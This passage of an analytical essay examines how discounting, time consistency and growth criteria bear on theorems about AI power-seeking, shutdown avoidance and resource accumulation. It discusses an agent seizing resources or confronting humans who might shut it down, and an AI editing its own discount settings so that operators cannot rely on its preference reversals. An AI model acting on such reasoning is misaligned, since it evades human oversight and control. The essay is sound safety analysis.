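A defender of the growth criterion can reply that three rounds are not a long run. An agent would have to play B for about 6,900 rounds before the chance of a disaster reached one half. Peters and Gell-Mann say their methods offer little insight into a bet that isn't part of a longer process, but they think such bets are rare because a gamble's outcome affects what a person can do afterwards.

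This reply runs into a problem with the seizure, which an agent might attempt only once. Suppose the agent's holdings grow at 5% a year whether it succeeds, fails or never tries. Its long-run growth rate is then the same in all three cases. If it tries, it has an even chance of being richer than if it had declined, however long it waits. The long-run criterion therefore doesn't favor either choice. The agent declines only if it treats the seizure as one of many similar gambles or has logarithmic utility.

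Toda mainly argues that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions to count as a science. This seems overstated, since he derives one himself: the share of wealth that a growth maximiser should hold in a risky asset. Experiments on people have also tested others. A more serious criticism is that the theory can't solve a simple problem in which someone earns, spends and invests over three periods. Doctor and colleagues similarly object that people care about what they consume along the way. These last two criticisms apply to any use of the growth criterion for an agent that must spend resources on its goal.

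Another objection is that the theory doesn't determine which transformed quantity to maximise. Ergodicity alone is not enough, because a function that is zero at every level of wealth has equal averages over time and across runs, but is no guide to choice. Peters and Adamou require a function that always increases with wealth and whose rate of change is ergodic. This determines which quantity to maximise for purely additive or purely multiplicative dynamics, and for some others. Collins points out that if an agent faces a mixture of additive and multiplicative gambles, such a function may be hard to construct.

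If the agent's holdings of 100 grow multiplicatively, it should maximise their expected logarithm and refuse to attempt the seizure, but if they grow additively, it should maximise the expected change, which is a gain of 402.5, and make the attempt. To predict what a growth maximiser would do, an analyst therefore has to find out whether a failed attempt would reduce the agent's later gains in proportion to what it lost.

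## Checking whether the agent keeps to its long-run plans

An agent that weights the far future heavily may plan to accumulate resources for decades, but the plan has little effect if the agent abandons it halfway. Some discount functions lead an agent to abandon its plan even when everything happens as it expected.

### A preference reversal

Suppose an agent with additive dynamics and an adaptive time frame can choose between 100 at one date and 150 two years later. It compares 100/H with 150/(H + 2), where H is the number of years until the earlier payment.

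| Time until the earlier payment | Growth from the 100, per year | Growth from the 150, per year | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 12.5 | Wait for 150 |
| 4 years | 25 | 25 | Indifferent |
| 1 year | 100 | 50 | Take 100 |

The agent prefers the 150 while the earlier payment is more than four years away, and the 100 after that. Adamou and colleagues give a general formula for the horizon at which this preference reversal happens, DA/(B − A), which here is 2 × 100/50 = 4 years. An exponential discounter never switches, because the only time that affects its choice is the delay between the two payments.

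If the agent's wealth also compounds at 5% a year and the payments are small, the switch comes earlier, when the first payment is 5.6 years away. At returns above about 20% a year, the agent prefers the 100 at every horizon, so it never switches.

The 150 could be the value of a computer cluster after two more years of expansion. Ten years ahead, the agent plans to keep expanding, but in the last four years it would rather sell. An analyst who looked only at the original plan would overestimate how much the agent will accumulate.

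### Which discount functions prevent reversals

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Robert Strotz (1955) asked when people who are free to reconsider a plan will stick to it. In his model, a person spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and discounts each date by how far away it is. The person keeps to the original plan only if the discount function is exponential, which Strotz called the "harmony case". In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

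Strotz distinguished discounting by distance in time from discounting by calendar date, and only the first can make a person reverse their plans. For example, someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason does not get stronger as the day approaches.

Lattimore and Hutter generalise the result to agents whose weights can also change with age. Let w(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if

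w(k, t) = α(k) × w(1, t) for every date t from k onwards,

where α(k) is a positive number that can vary with age but not with the date of the reward. In other words, the weights at every age must be a rescaled copy of one fixed schedule.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change which plan is best, but any other change can make the agent reverse its plans. Suppose the young agent is indifferent between rewards at two dates. If the ratio of the two weights later changes, the agent will come to prefer one of the rewards. If the other reward had been slightly larger, the young agent would have preferred it and the older agent would still reject it. The ratio must therefore stay the same at every age, for every pair of dates.

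If the weights depend only on delay, the agent will keep to its long-run plans only if the ratio between the weights for years ten and eleven equals the ratio between those for this year and next year. Each year's weight is then the same fraction of the previous year's, which is exponential discounting. The growth-derived hyperbola doesn't have this constant ratio. For payments two years apart, its ratio is H/(H + 2), which is 0.83 when the earlier payment is ten years away and 0.33 when it is one year away.

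The theorem covers all environments, so an agent that violates its condition may still keep to its plans in a particular one. Many game-playing programs violate the condition by looking a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious problems are rare because few games reward postponement in the way that would cause them. They also prove that small violations, such as rounding errors in γ, cause only small losses.

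Large violations can be disastrous. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. As in Hutter's example, the agent collects a single reward when it stops, and waiting raises that reward slightly, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At every step the agent plans to stop at the next one, but then it puts off stopping again, so it never receives anything. If waiting means acquiring computers, such reversals can therefore prolong accumulation as well as cut it short.

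### A change of mind or of circumstances

Adamou and colleagues say that a reversal in their model reflects "a change of circumstances and not of mind". Their agent always prefers faster growth, and only the growth rates of the two options change.

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties that help explain the disagreement. Preferences are stationary if delaying two payments by the same amount never changes how the agent ranks them. They are time invariant if the ranking depends on how far away the payments are when the agent chooses, not on the calendar date. They are time consistent if the agent ranks two payments with fixed dates the same way no matter when it compares them. Any two of these properties imply the third.

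The growth maximiser in the example applies the same rule every day, so its preferences are time invariant. But they are not stationary, and together these facts rule out time consistency. Adamou and colleagues call an agent consistent if its criterion never changes, and the growth maximiser meets that definition. It does not meet the definition used by Strotz, Halevy, and Lattimore and Hutter, which requires that the agent's plans never change.

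The plans matter more for predicting behaviour. Suppose the agent owns a claim to 100 in year ten. Today it would swap this for 121 in year twelve, which raises its growth from 10 to 10.08 a year. In year nine it would swap the 121 for 41 in year ten, which raises its growth from 40.3 to 41 a year. Each swap raises growth measured from the time of the swap, but together they leave the agent with 41 in year ten instead of 100.

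Adamou and colleagues' reply is convincing if taking the early payment gives the agent access to better opportunities than before. In year nine, the agent counts 100 in one year's time as growth of 100 a year, as if it could earn another 100 the year after. But suppose every new choice again offers 100 after ten years or 150 after twelve. An agent that always waits for the 150 earns 12.5 a year. Taking the 100 would start the next cycle two years sooner, which adds 25, but the total of 125 is still less than 150. This comparison is the same in every year of the cycle, so an agent that maximised its long-run rate this way would never reverse its choice.

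This calculation goes beyond the published model, but it suggests that an analyst should check why an agent switches to the early payment. The switch may be right if the agent's prospects after that payment have improved, but the agent should keep waiting if the payment is merely closer.

Questioning an agent on a single day is also not enough, because it tests only whether the agent's preferences are stationary. In Halevy's experiments, about half of the students whose choices were inconsistent over time had stationary preferences.

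### Discounting by age

An agent can avoid reversals without discounting exponentially if it gives each date a fixed weight at the start. Hutter proposes giving a reward at step k of the agent's life the weight 1/(k(k + 1)). The weights from step k onwards add up to 1/k, and those from step 2k onwards add up to half that, so the effective horizon at step k is k steps. If a step is a year, the agent's horizon grows from ten years at age ten to fifty years at age fifty. Hutter suggests that people are similar, since they seldom plan further ahead than the number of years they have already lived.

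Suppose this agent can take 100 in a given year or 150 two years after that. It waits for the 150 if the 100 is due in the agent's ninth year or later, and otherwise takes the 100. For any given pair of payment dates, it makes the same choice whatever its age when asked, so it never reverses its plan.

The growing horizon also affects saving. In the saving problem with η = 1, an agent spends a share of its wealth equal to its current weight divided by the total of its remaining weights. With Hutter's weights, this share is about 1/k at age k. At a 5% return, a wealth of 100 in year one falls until about year 20, when it reaches about 13, then rises to about 141 by year 100. Someone who tested the agent only in its first few years would see it drawing down its wealth, although it had planned from the start to accumulate later.

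Whether hyperbolic discounting makes an agent reverse its plans depends on the date from which it measures delay. Sozou's agent, which discounts for an unknown hazard, always measures from the same date and only rescales its weights as it survives, so it keeps to its plans. It would reverse them if it ignored how long it had survived and restarted the same hyperbola every year.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that such an agent's best action depends on how much time has passed. If it starts by expecting a hazard of 5% a year, it should expect 2.5% a year after surviving twenty years.

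### Binding later choices

An inconsistent agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees its reversals. *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024) distinguishes naive investors, who make a new best plan each period, from sophisticated ones, who choose a plan they will have no reason to abandon later. A pre-committing investor makes a plan once and keeps to it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a naive agent who doesn't predict that she will want to stop at a doughnut shop when she gets close to it.

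In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent turns down the best plan because it knows it would not follow through. The same can happen when an agent accumulates resources. Suppose our agent can start a project that will let it choose, in year nine, between selling for 100 in year ten and expanding until year twelve for 150. Or it can do ordinary work for 110 in year ten. Measured from today, waiting for the 150 gives growth of 12.5 a year, ordinary work gives 11, and selling early gives 10.

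| Agent | What it does | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts the project, then sells early | 100 in year ten |
| Sophisticated, unable to bind itself | Does ordinary work | 110 in year ten |
| Sophisticated, able to bind itself | Starts the project and completes it | 150 in year twelve, less the cost of binding |

The agent would give up to 18 of the 150 to bind its later choice, because today it values 132 in year twelve as much as 110 in year ten. Strotz described this strategy, called precommitment, in which people rule out later options or arrange a penalty for taking them.

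An agent that plans to accumulate resources for decades has many chances to stop. If its discounting makes stopping attractive whenever the reward is close, a naive agent will start such plans and sell early, while a sophisticated one may never start them. The agent is likely to complete the plan only if it can bind itself, for example through contracts with penalties or assets that are hard to sell.

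An AI agent that could edit its own settings might be able to lock in the weights it now gives to each future date. It would then meet the condition in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem and keep to its plans. This suggests that an agent that foresees its reversals has a reason to change how it discounts, so its operators shouldn't rely on those reversals to limit accumulation. The change would protect the agent's present goals from its later self, much like the drive to protect one's goals that Omohundro described.

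Foresight can also stop an agent from accumulating forever. In the example with two-step lookahead, the agent does best to stop now if it knows that it would also wait at the next step. Lattimore and Hutter find two plans that this agent would never want to abandon, one to stop at odd-numbered steps and the other to stop at even-numbered ones. It therefore gets 1/2 or 2/3 instead of nothing.

Such plans are harder to predict than an ordinary best plan. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists under their assumptions, but there may be several, with different rewards. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) notes that in some problems with finitely many states, no such plan exists unless the agent can choose at random. Researchers have begun to design learning algorithms to find these plans, but *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent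 Control Problems* (2026) describes progress in continuous time as very limited.

### Hyperbolic discounting in reinforcement learning

Fedus and colleagues built an agent that discounts hyperbolically. As in Sozou's derivation, the hyperbola is an average of exponential functions, so the agent learns the value of each action under several discount factors, then acts on a weighted sum of these values. It did better than Rainbow, a strong exponential agent, in 14 of 19 Atari games. But another agent that learned the same values and acted on only one of them, and so discounted exponentially, did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning over several horizons at once, not from discounting hyperbolically.

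Schultheis and colleagues object that this agent's policy is the same at every time step, in effect restarting its hyperbola each time, although the best policy for a hyperbolic discounter changes over time. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, correct this by giving more weight, as a game goes on, to the values learned with high discount factors. Their agent follows the plan that was best at the start, which is what they mean by "time-consistent". They also say their method captures preference reversals. In Halevy's terms, these are failures of stationarity, because the agent treats the same delay differently depending on how far in the future it falls, but still keeps to its plan.

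The corrected agent scored higher than Fedus and colleagues' method in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a mean improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%. Some of this gain came from having access to the time. When Moghimi and colleagues also gave the time to the uncorrected agent, the corrected agent scored higher in 33 games, with a mean improvement of 15.73% and a median of 8.02%.

In 36 games, the corrected agent also beat an exponential agent that learned over the same ten horizons, with a median improvement of 17.0%. However, the exponential agent didn't receive the time as an input, so this result doesn't show how much the hyperbolic discounting contributed.

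Moghimi and colleagues also calculate how discounting affects the choice of a target on a grid where the agent can move only up or right. One target has a certain payoff, and each of the others has two equally likely payoffs. The table shows the best target under exponential discounting with γ = 0.8 and under the hyperbola 1/(1 + κt) with κ = 1.

| Attitude to risk | Best target, exponential | Best target, hyperbolic |
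|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
| Moderately averse | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
| Strongly averse | 20 for certain, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

Compared with exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target and both risk-averse agents choose later ones. The hyperbola falls faster than the exponential over the first few steps and more slowly after that. Moving from the 2-move target to the 4-move one multiplies the weight the agent gives to the reward by 0.64 under exponential discounting and 0.50 under hyperbolic discounting. Moving from 6 moves to 10 multiplies it by 0.41 under exponential discounting and 0.60 under hyperbolic. The risk-averse agents reject the two nearest targets because those might yield nothing, so they choose among distant targets,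 where the hyperbolic discounter is more patient. Whether hyperbolic discounting favours slow investments therefore depends on the agent's attitude to risk and what else it could choose.

In another experiment by Moghimi and colleagues, which is closer to accumulation, an agent starts with 100 and invests it for 30 periods. Halfway through, it can buy a goal that costs 100, and at the end it can buy one that costs 150 but is worth twice as much. With hyperbolic discounting (κ = 0.05), a risk-neutral agent bought the early goal in 44% of runs and reached the late goal in 59%. With exponential discounting (γ = 0.99), it bought the early goal in 28% of runs and reached the late goal in 70%.

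Moghimi and colleagues take this as evidence that exponential discounting fails to capture preference reversals. But the hyperbolic curve was also steeper over the 15 periods between the goals, giving the later goal a relative weight of 0.70, compared with 0.86 under the exponential curve. An exponential agent with γ of about 0.977 would have faced the same trade-off, so steeper discounting alone could explain the result, rather than the shape of the curve.

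## Checking which power-seeking results depend on discounting

The best-known theorems about power-seeking assume exponential discounting, but some rely on it more than others. To find out which would still hold under a different discount function, an analyst has to check how each proof uses the discount factor γ.

### How the theorems measure power

Most of the theorems build on the model in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which is a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. The agent is always in one of finitely many states, and each action moves it to another state or keeps it in the same one. The agent's goal is represented by a reward function, which gives each state a number that the agent receives whenever it is there. The agent follows the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest discounted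 total reward.

In this model, a state gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there under many different goals. To calculate it, we draw a reward function R at random, find the highest discounted total V*(s, γ) that the agent could get starting from state s, and average over all the possible draws:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step.

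Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 0.5. An agent that can immediately move to any of n states and stay there has a power of n/(n + 1), the expected value of the best of n draws. This is 0.67 for two states and 0.91 for ten.

The discount factor γ can change which of two states gives an agent more power. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one state lets the agent choose immediately between two permanent states, and another makes it wait a step before choosing among three. The first state's power is 2/3 and the second's is 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.75γ, so the second gives more power only if γ is above 2/3.

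### Results that hold for every discount factor

Turner and colleagues published a revised version in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. It includes theorems that compare sets of options and hold for every γ. In the paper's main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room has two further states. The agent can stay in either state on the right but in only one on the left. Everything it can do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right, but not vice versa.

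If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their right-hand counterparts makes going right better. Each goal that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so going right is better for at least half of the goals we can make by rearranging the same rewards. By the same argument, entering either room is better than shutting down for at least half of these goals, because shutting down leaves the agent with a single state.

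The value of γ doesn't matter here because a plan on the left and its counterpart on the right reach matching states at the same steps, so any discount function gives those states equal weight. The argument should also work for the hybrid and for any other positive weights with a finite total, provided that the right-hand region contains a complete copy of the left-hand one. If the weights lead to preference reversals, the argument covers only the agent's first choice, because the agent may later abandon its plan.

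But the plans must also match in timing. If the agent needed three extra steps to enter the right-hand room, the plans would no longer match and the theorem would not apply. Likewise, an agent that must spend years acquiring computers gets more options, but gets them later. The theorems that hold for every γ therefore don't cover the kind of accumulation that discounting might discourage. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that few environments have the exact symmetries these theorems require.

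For some goals, discounting makes no difference even when resources take time to acquire. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, considers an agent that receives a reward in only one state and whose actions have deterministic effects. Its best policy at every γ is to take the shortest route to that state, so it would gather resources only if they got it there sooner. γ can matter when outcomes are random. Suppose a quick route has a 50% chance of failing permanently, while a safe route takes one step longer. The agent should take the quick route if γ is below one half and the safe one if γ is above it.

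### Results for agents that hardly discount

The revised paper also has theorems about agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited period, which corresponds to γ = 1. These theorems require less exact symmetry. Rewards earned along the way don't affect the long-run average, so only the agent's final state, or the cycle of states it repeats forever, matters. Given two similar sets of final states or cycles, the larger set contains the best outcome for most goals. Shutdown is only one final state, so avoiding it is optimal for most goals. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open.

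The 2019 version quantifies this tendency for a small grid with 11 states, in any of which the agent can stay. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, 10/11 of goals favour avoiding any particular state as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues add that if the agent must act to avoid being forced into that state, the same fraction of goals favour acting, "no matter how complex the preventative action". This is true only because an agent with γ near 1 loses almost nothing by spending a thousand steps on prevention.

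Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

Their measure of power is poorly suited to describing accumulation at γ = 1. Turner proves that if an agent with γ = 1 can stay where it is, no other action gives it more power in expectation. Suppose an agent is ten steps away from a choice among ten permanent states, and the states along the way also have random rewards. If γ = 0.95, its power is 0.74, and making the journey raises it to 0.91. If γ = 0.999, its power is already 0.905 before the journey. At γ = 1 the journey adds nothing, because the agent can make it whenever it likes. The theorems for γ = 1 are therefore better evidence that agents would avoid losing options than that they would work to gain them.

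Turner also shows that the action that seeks the most power can change with γ. Near γ = 0, that action leads to the state with the most options on the next step. At higher values of γ, the states the agent can eventually reach matter more. An analyst therefore can't label an action "power-seeking" without specifying how the agent discounts.

The action that brings more power is also not always the best one for most goals. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can reach three final outcomes from the more powerful state and only two of them from the less powerful state. With γ = 1, two thirds of goals favour going to the less powerful state, because the more powerful state is a detour unless the agent wants the third outcome.

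### What it costs to wait for more options

Suppose an agent can either take one outcome now or spend k steps gathering resources and then choose the best of ten other outcomes. It earns nothing while it waits. If we draw the value of each outcome uniformly between 0 and 1, the first is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the ten 0.91. Waiting is better on average if the discount factor δ(k) is above 0.5/0.91, or 0.55.

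We can also count the goals for which waiting is best, as in the theorems. An agent with a particular goal knows the value of each outcome, and it waits if δ(k) times the value of the best of the ten is more than the value of the first. The chance that the first outcome is worth less than x is x, so the share of goals that favour waiting is δ(k) × 10/11. Without discounting, this share is 10/11, the same as in the grid. It falls below one half when δ(k) falls below 0.55.

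For the hyperbola and the hybrid in the next table, the first outcome arrives ten steps after the decision, so H = 10. The hybrid returns 5.13% per step.

| Discount function | Longest worthwhile wait | Goals that favour a 10-step wait | Goals that favour a 50-step wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 91% | 91% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 59 steps | 82% | 55% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 11 steps | 54% | 7% |
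| Hyperbola | 8 steps | 45% | 15% |
| Hybrid | 4 steps | 27% | 1% |

A tendency that holds for 91% of goals without discounting can therefore almost disappear if gathering the resources takes long enough. An agent that acts once a day and takes ten years to acquire its computers would need a γ above about 0.9998 for waiting to be worthwhile on average.

More options do little to offset the delay in this example, because no outcome can be worth more than 1. With a million outcomes to choose from instead of ten, the agent with γ = 0.95 would wait 13 steps instead of 11. If the values had no upper limit and followed an exponential distribution with the same mean, the agent would wait 20 steps for the best of ten and 51 for the best of a million. The gain from accumulating resources therefore depends on what they can achieve for the agent's goal as well as on how the agent discounts.

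The assumption that the agent earns nothing while it waits also matters. In Turner and colleagues' model, the states along the way have random rewards that average 0.5, so the agent loses nothing on average by waiting. An agent that stops its ordinary work to acquire computers is closer to the example here. An agent that can keep working while copies of itself acquire the computers may lose very little by the delay.

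*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a model of an agent that can confront the humans who might shut it down. Confrontation is worthwhile only if γ is above a critical value, which depends on the model's other parameters. The paper also describes Turner and colleagues' theorems as proving that the optimal policy "almost surely" avoids shutdown. This overstates the theorems, since one goal in 11 favours the avoided state even in the grid example.

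### Replacing the discount function

No one appears to have proved these theorems for growth-derived discounting, so the rest of this comparison is inference. The simplest case is an agent with multiplicative dynamics and a fixed time frame. Its discount function, e^(−rD), is the same as exponential discounting with γ = e^(−r), so all the proofs apply. But the agent's return, r, now sets γ and therefore determines which results apply. With r = 5.13% per step, γ is 0.95, which is far from 1 if the resources take hundreds of steps to acquire.

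Other discount functions are harder to fit into the model. Turner and colleagues consider only stationary policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. One of these is always optimal under exponential discounting, but under other discount functions the best action may also depend on the date. An analyst can handle this by including the date in the state, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives equations for calculating values under any time-consistent discount weights with a finite total. But the agent then never returns to an earlier state, so the model has infinitely many states and no cycles. The original proofs assume a finite number of states, and those for γ = 1 depend on where the agent ends up.

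The measure of power is easier to adapt. If w(t) is the weight on a reward t steps ahead, we can find the highest achievable weighted total of future rewards for each goal, average these totals over goals, and divide by the sum of the weights from t = 1 onwards. Setting w(t) = γ^t gives the original formula.

The hyperbola's weights add up to infinity, so we have to cut them off at some date T and let T increase. Hutter notes that giving every reward up to a cut-off a weight of 1, and later ones a weight of 0, produces the ordinary average. The hyperbola gives earlier rewards more weight than the ordinary average does, but if a stream of rewards has a long-run average, its hyperbolic average approaches the same number as T increases. The two methods therefore agree on which of two such streams is better if their long-run averages differ.

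Average reward and the hyperbolic average can differ when a reward stream has no long-run average. Suppose an agent receives 1 at every step for a while, then 0 for twice as long, then 1 for twice as long again, and so on. Its average reward keeps moving between about one third and two thirds. The hyperbolic average approaches one half, because each run eventually has about the same total weight as the one before.

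The theorems about average reward should therefore apply approximately to a hyperbolic agent with a late enough cut-off, though it may have to be extremely late. Suppose that H = 10 and the outcomes in the best-of-ten example are permanent, so the agent receives its reward at every step from then on. With a cut-off of 1,000 steps, the hyperbolic agent would wait up to about 70 steps for the larger choice, while an agent that maximised its average reward over the same period would wait up to about 450. With a cut-off of a million steps, the limits are about 1,770 and 450,000 steps. The comparison also relies on adding up hyperbolic weights, which the growth criterion does not justify.

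The hybrid behaves very differently because its weights fall at least as fast as those of an exponential. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, such weights have a bounded effective horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this horizon for any share of the total weight, not just one half. For an exponential agent with γ = 0.95, at least 99% of the weight is in the next 90 steps. The same is true of the hybrid with r = 5.13%, since its weights fall by more than 5% at every step. The conjecture about resources would therefore cover the hybrid only if r were close to zero.

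None of this limits the growth maximiser, which keeps accumulating whatever return it earns. The theorems do not apply to this agent, because they are about how many goals favour an action and the growth maximiser has only one goal.

### A resource model without discounting

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly. They divide the universe into regions, and in each region an agent can use resources to change things or collect more resources. The agent cares only about the final state of the universe, so it doesn't discount and doesn't mind how long its plan takes.

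The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for a region that may need some resources at first but later replaces them, such as building solar panels. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would provide resources that let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. Every optimal plan then takes resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, it still takes them as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

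Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI would not leave humans alone just because space contains far more energy than Earth, since it could collect both. Anyone who claims it would ignore Earth has to show that taking Earth's resources would use more resources than it gained. They think this is implausible, since each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. By the same reasoning, the AI would prefer trade to force only while trade gained it more resources.

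Without discounting, even a tiny gain justifies a very long delay. In a simplified version of one of their examples, an agent burns the contents of one region for energy, which it uses to switch bits in another region from 0 to 1. Each switch takes one step, and the agent receives one unit of reward per switched bit, but only when it stops. Switching another bit therefore raises the reward from n to n + 1 and delays it by a step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, this is worthwhile until the agent has switched 19 bits, and switching a twentieth leaves the discounted reward unchanged. With γ = 0.99, it is worthwhile until the agent has switched 99 bits.

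By contrast, if a growth maximiser with additive dynamics needs ten steps to prepare before it can switch the first bit, its growth rate is n/(10 + n), which always rises with n. It therefore plans to use up the whole region, like an agent that does not discount. Under the hybrid with a return of 5.13%, the agent plans to stop after 10 bits. The result depends strongly on whether the agent could have invested an earlier reward.

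Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is unrealistic, because it always finds the best plan and exists separately from the universe it acts on. The independent regions also make resources easier to collect, since the agent can work in all of them at once. If collecting resources does not delay anything else the agent wants to do, even steep discounting gives it little reason to stop.

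### From useful power to catastrophic power

Critics have a more general objection that applies whatever discount function the theorems use. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to establish the third claim, and he thinks the theorems support at most weaker ones.

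He argues, in part, that shutdown avoidance matters a great deal if an AI agent is already trying to take over, but does not show that the agent would try to take over in the first place. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise concludes that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial further assumptions to support a conclusion about catastrophe.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems depend on how we count states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. This holds for every γ, as the original result does.

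If we accept this conclusion, we could make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland. If we instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, we are no longer treating all states alike, so we can't use the number of states to show that the agent would avoid shutdown either. A defender of the theorems could count only the outcomes that an agent's goals distinguish, but this would require knowing something about those goals, and the theorems were meant to apply without such knowledge.

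His last objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards tells us little about the agent. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if we swapped the two numbers, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that their results describe what to expect without any information about the goal, and that designers usually try to specify a good one, though it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

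How far the theorems apply to trained systems is a separate question. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Krakovna and Kramár extended the analysis in 2023 to goals that agents learn in training, and argued that such agents would probably avoid shutdown in new situations. It also notes Turner's own warning that trained policies do not necessarily aim at reward. Likewise, a trained system may not discount the future at the rate used in its training.

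Tarsney offers a partial defence that does not use discounting. His agent makes a finite series of choices and cares only about the final outcome. It has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He proves that if one option makes available everything a second option does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option expands the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept some sacrifice or risk to get it.

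This result does not mention time, but delay can still prevent it from applying. An agent that spends ten years acquiring computers can no longer deliver a result in year one, so neither acquiring computers nor acting immediately allows every outcome that the other does. We could try to match early outcomes with late ones, but Tarsney's method for doing this assumes that random goals treat all outcomes alike. A discounting agent systematically prefers early outcomes. We infer that his defence leaves open whether most agents would give up early results to gain resources.

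Tarsney thinks that some pairs of options cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and makes the rest equally likely. The first option is better for an agent that dislikes only one outcome, because it can rule that outcome out, while the second is better for an agent that likes only one outcome, because it gives that outcome a 25% chance rather than the 11% it would have under the first.

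The prediction is stronger for agents that could obtain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney thinks most agents would find this tempting unless they had to give up a lot to get it or already expected to do well without it. In a world with many powerful agents, where none could expect that much control, he thinks the thesis might predict very little. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if a group of friends will all accept any pizza that one of them suggests, each has absolute power over the order.

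Discounting limits even this temptation if power takes time to acquire. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1 and absolute power would guarantee it. With γ = 0.95 per year, an agent should wait at most 13 years for absolute power if it could have an outcome worth 0.5 now, and at most two years if it could have one worth 0.9.

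## Testing whether wealth growth can stand in for the agent's own goal

The growth criterion is about wealth, but an AI agent may have a different goal, such as playing chess well or forecasting the weather accurately. Before applying a growth-derived discount function to such an agent, an analyst has to check whether anything in its plans behaves like wealth.

### Questions to ask about the goal

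- Is there one quantity that the agent can always turn into progress on its goal?
- Does this quantity produce more of itself when the agent reinvests it?
- Does more of it always help?
- Does the goal have a deadline?
- Does the goal rule out some ways of getting more?

Wealth growth is a nearly ideal stand-in for the goal of an agent that wants to know as many digits of π as possible at some distant date. The agent can rent out its computers and use the income to buy more, and having more computers always lets it compute more digits.

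In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish between controlling resources that matter to people and being well placed to reach one's own goal whatever happens. A traveller with money for a taxi is better placed than one without, because the bus may break down. But money does little for someone who wants to become a monk, and a mathematician who would cross the street for $10 million might not give up years of research to earn it. Levinstein and Rushing expect capable agents to try to be well placed to reach their goals, but not necessarily to seek control of resources. In their example, an AI that calculates π might do better to support an economy that keeps making and improving chips than to seize the chip factories.

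The analyst's choice of quantity also changes the discount function. Suppose a chess program gains 50 rating points each time its computing power doubles, and its computing power grows at 5% a year, so its rating rises by a steady 3.6 points a year. Computing power grows exponentially, so δ(D) for a gift of computers is e^(−0.05D). The rating grows linearly, so δ is 1 for a gift that adds rating points directly, such as a better book of openings. Both are right, so the analyst has to specify what the gift consists of.

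### The turnpike theorem

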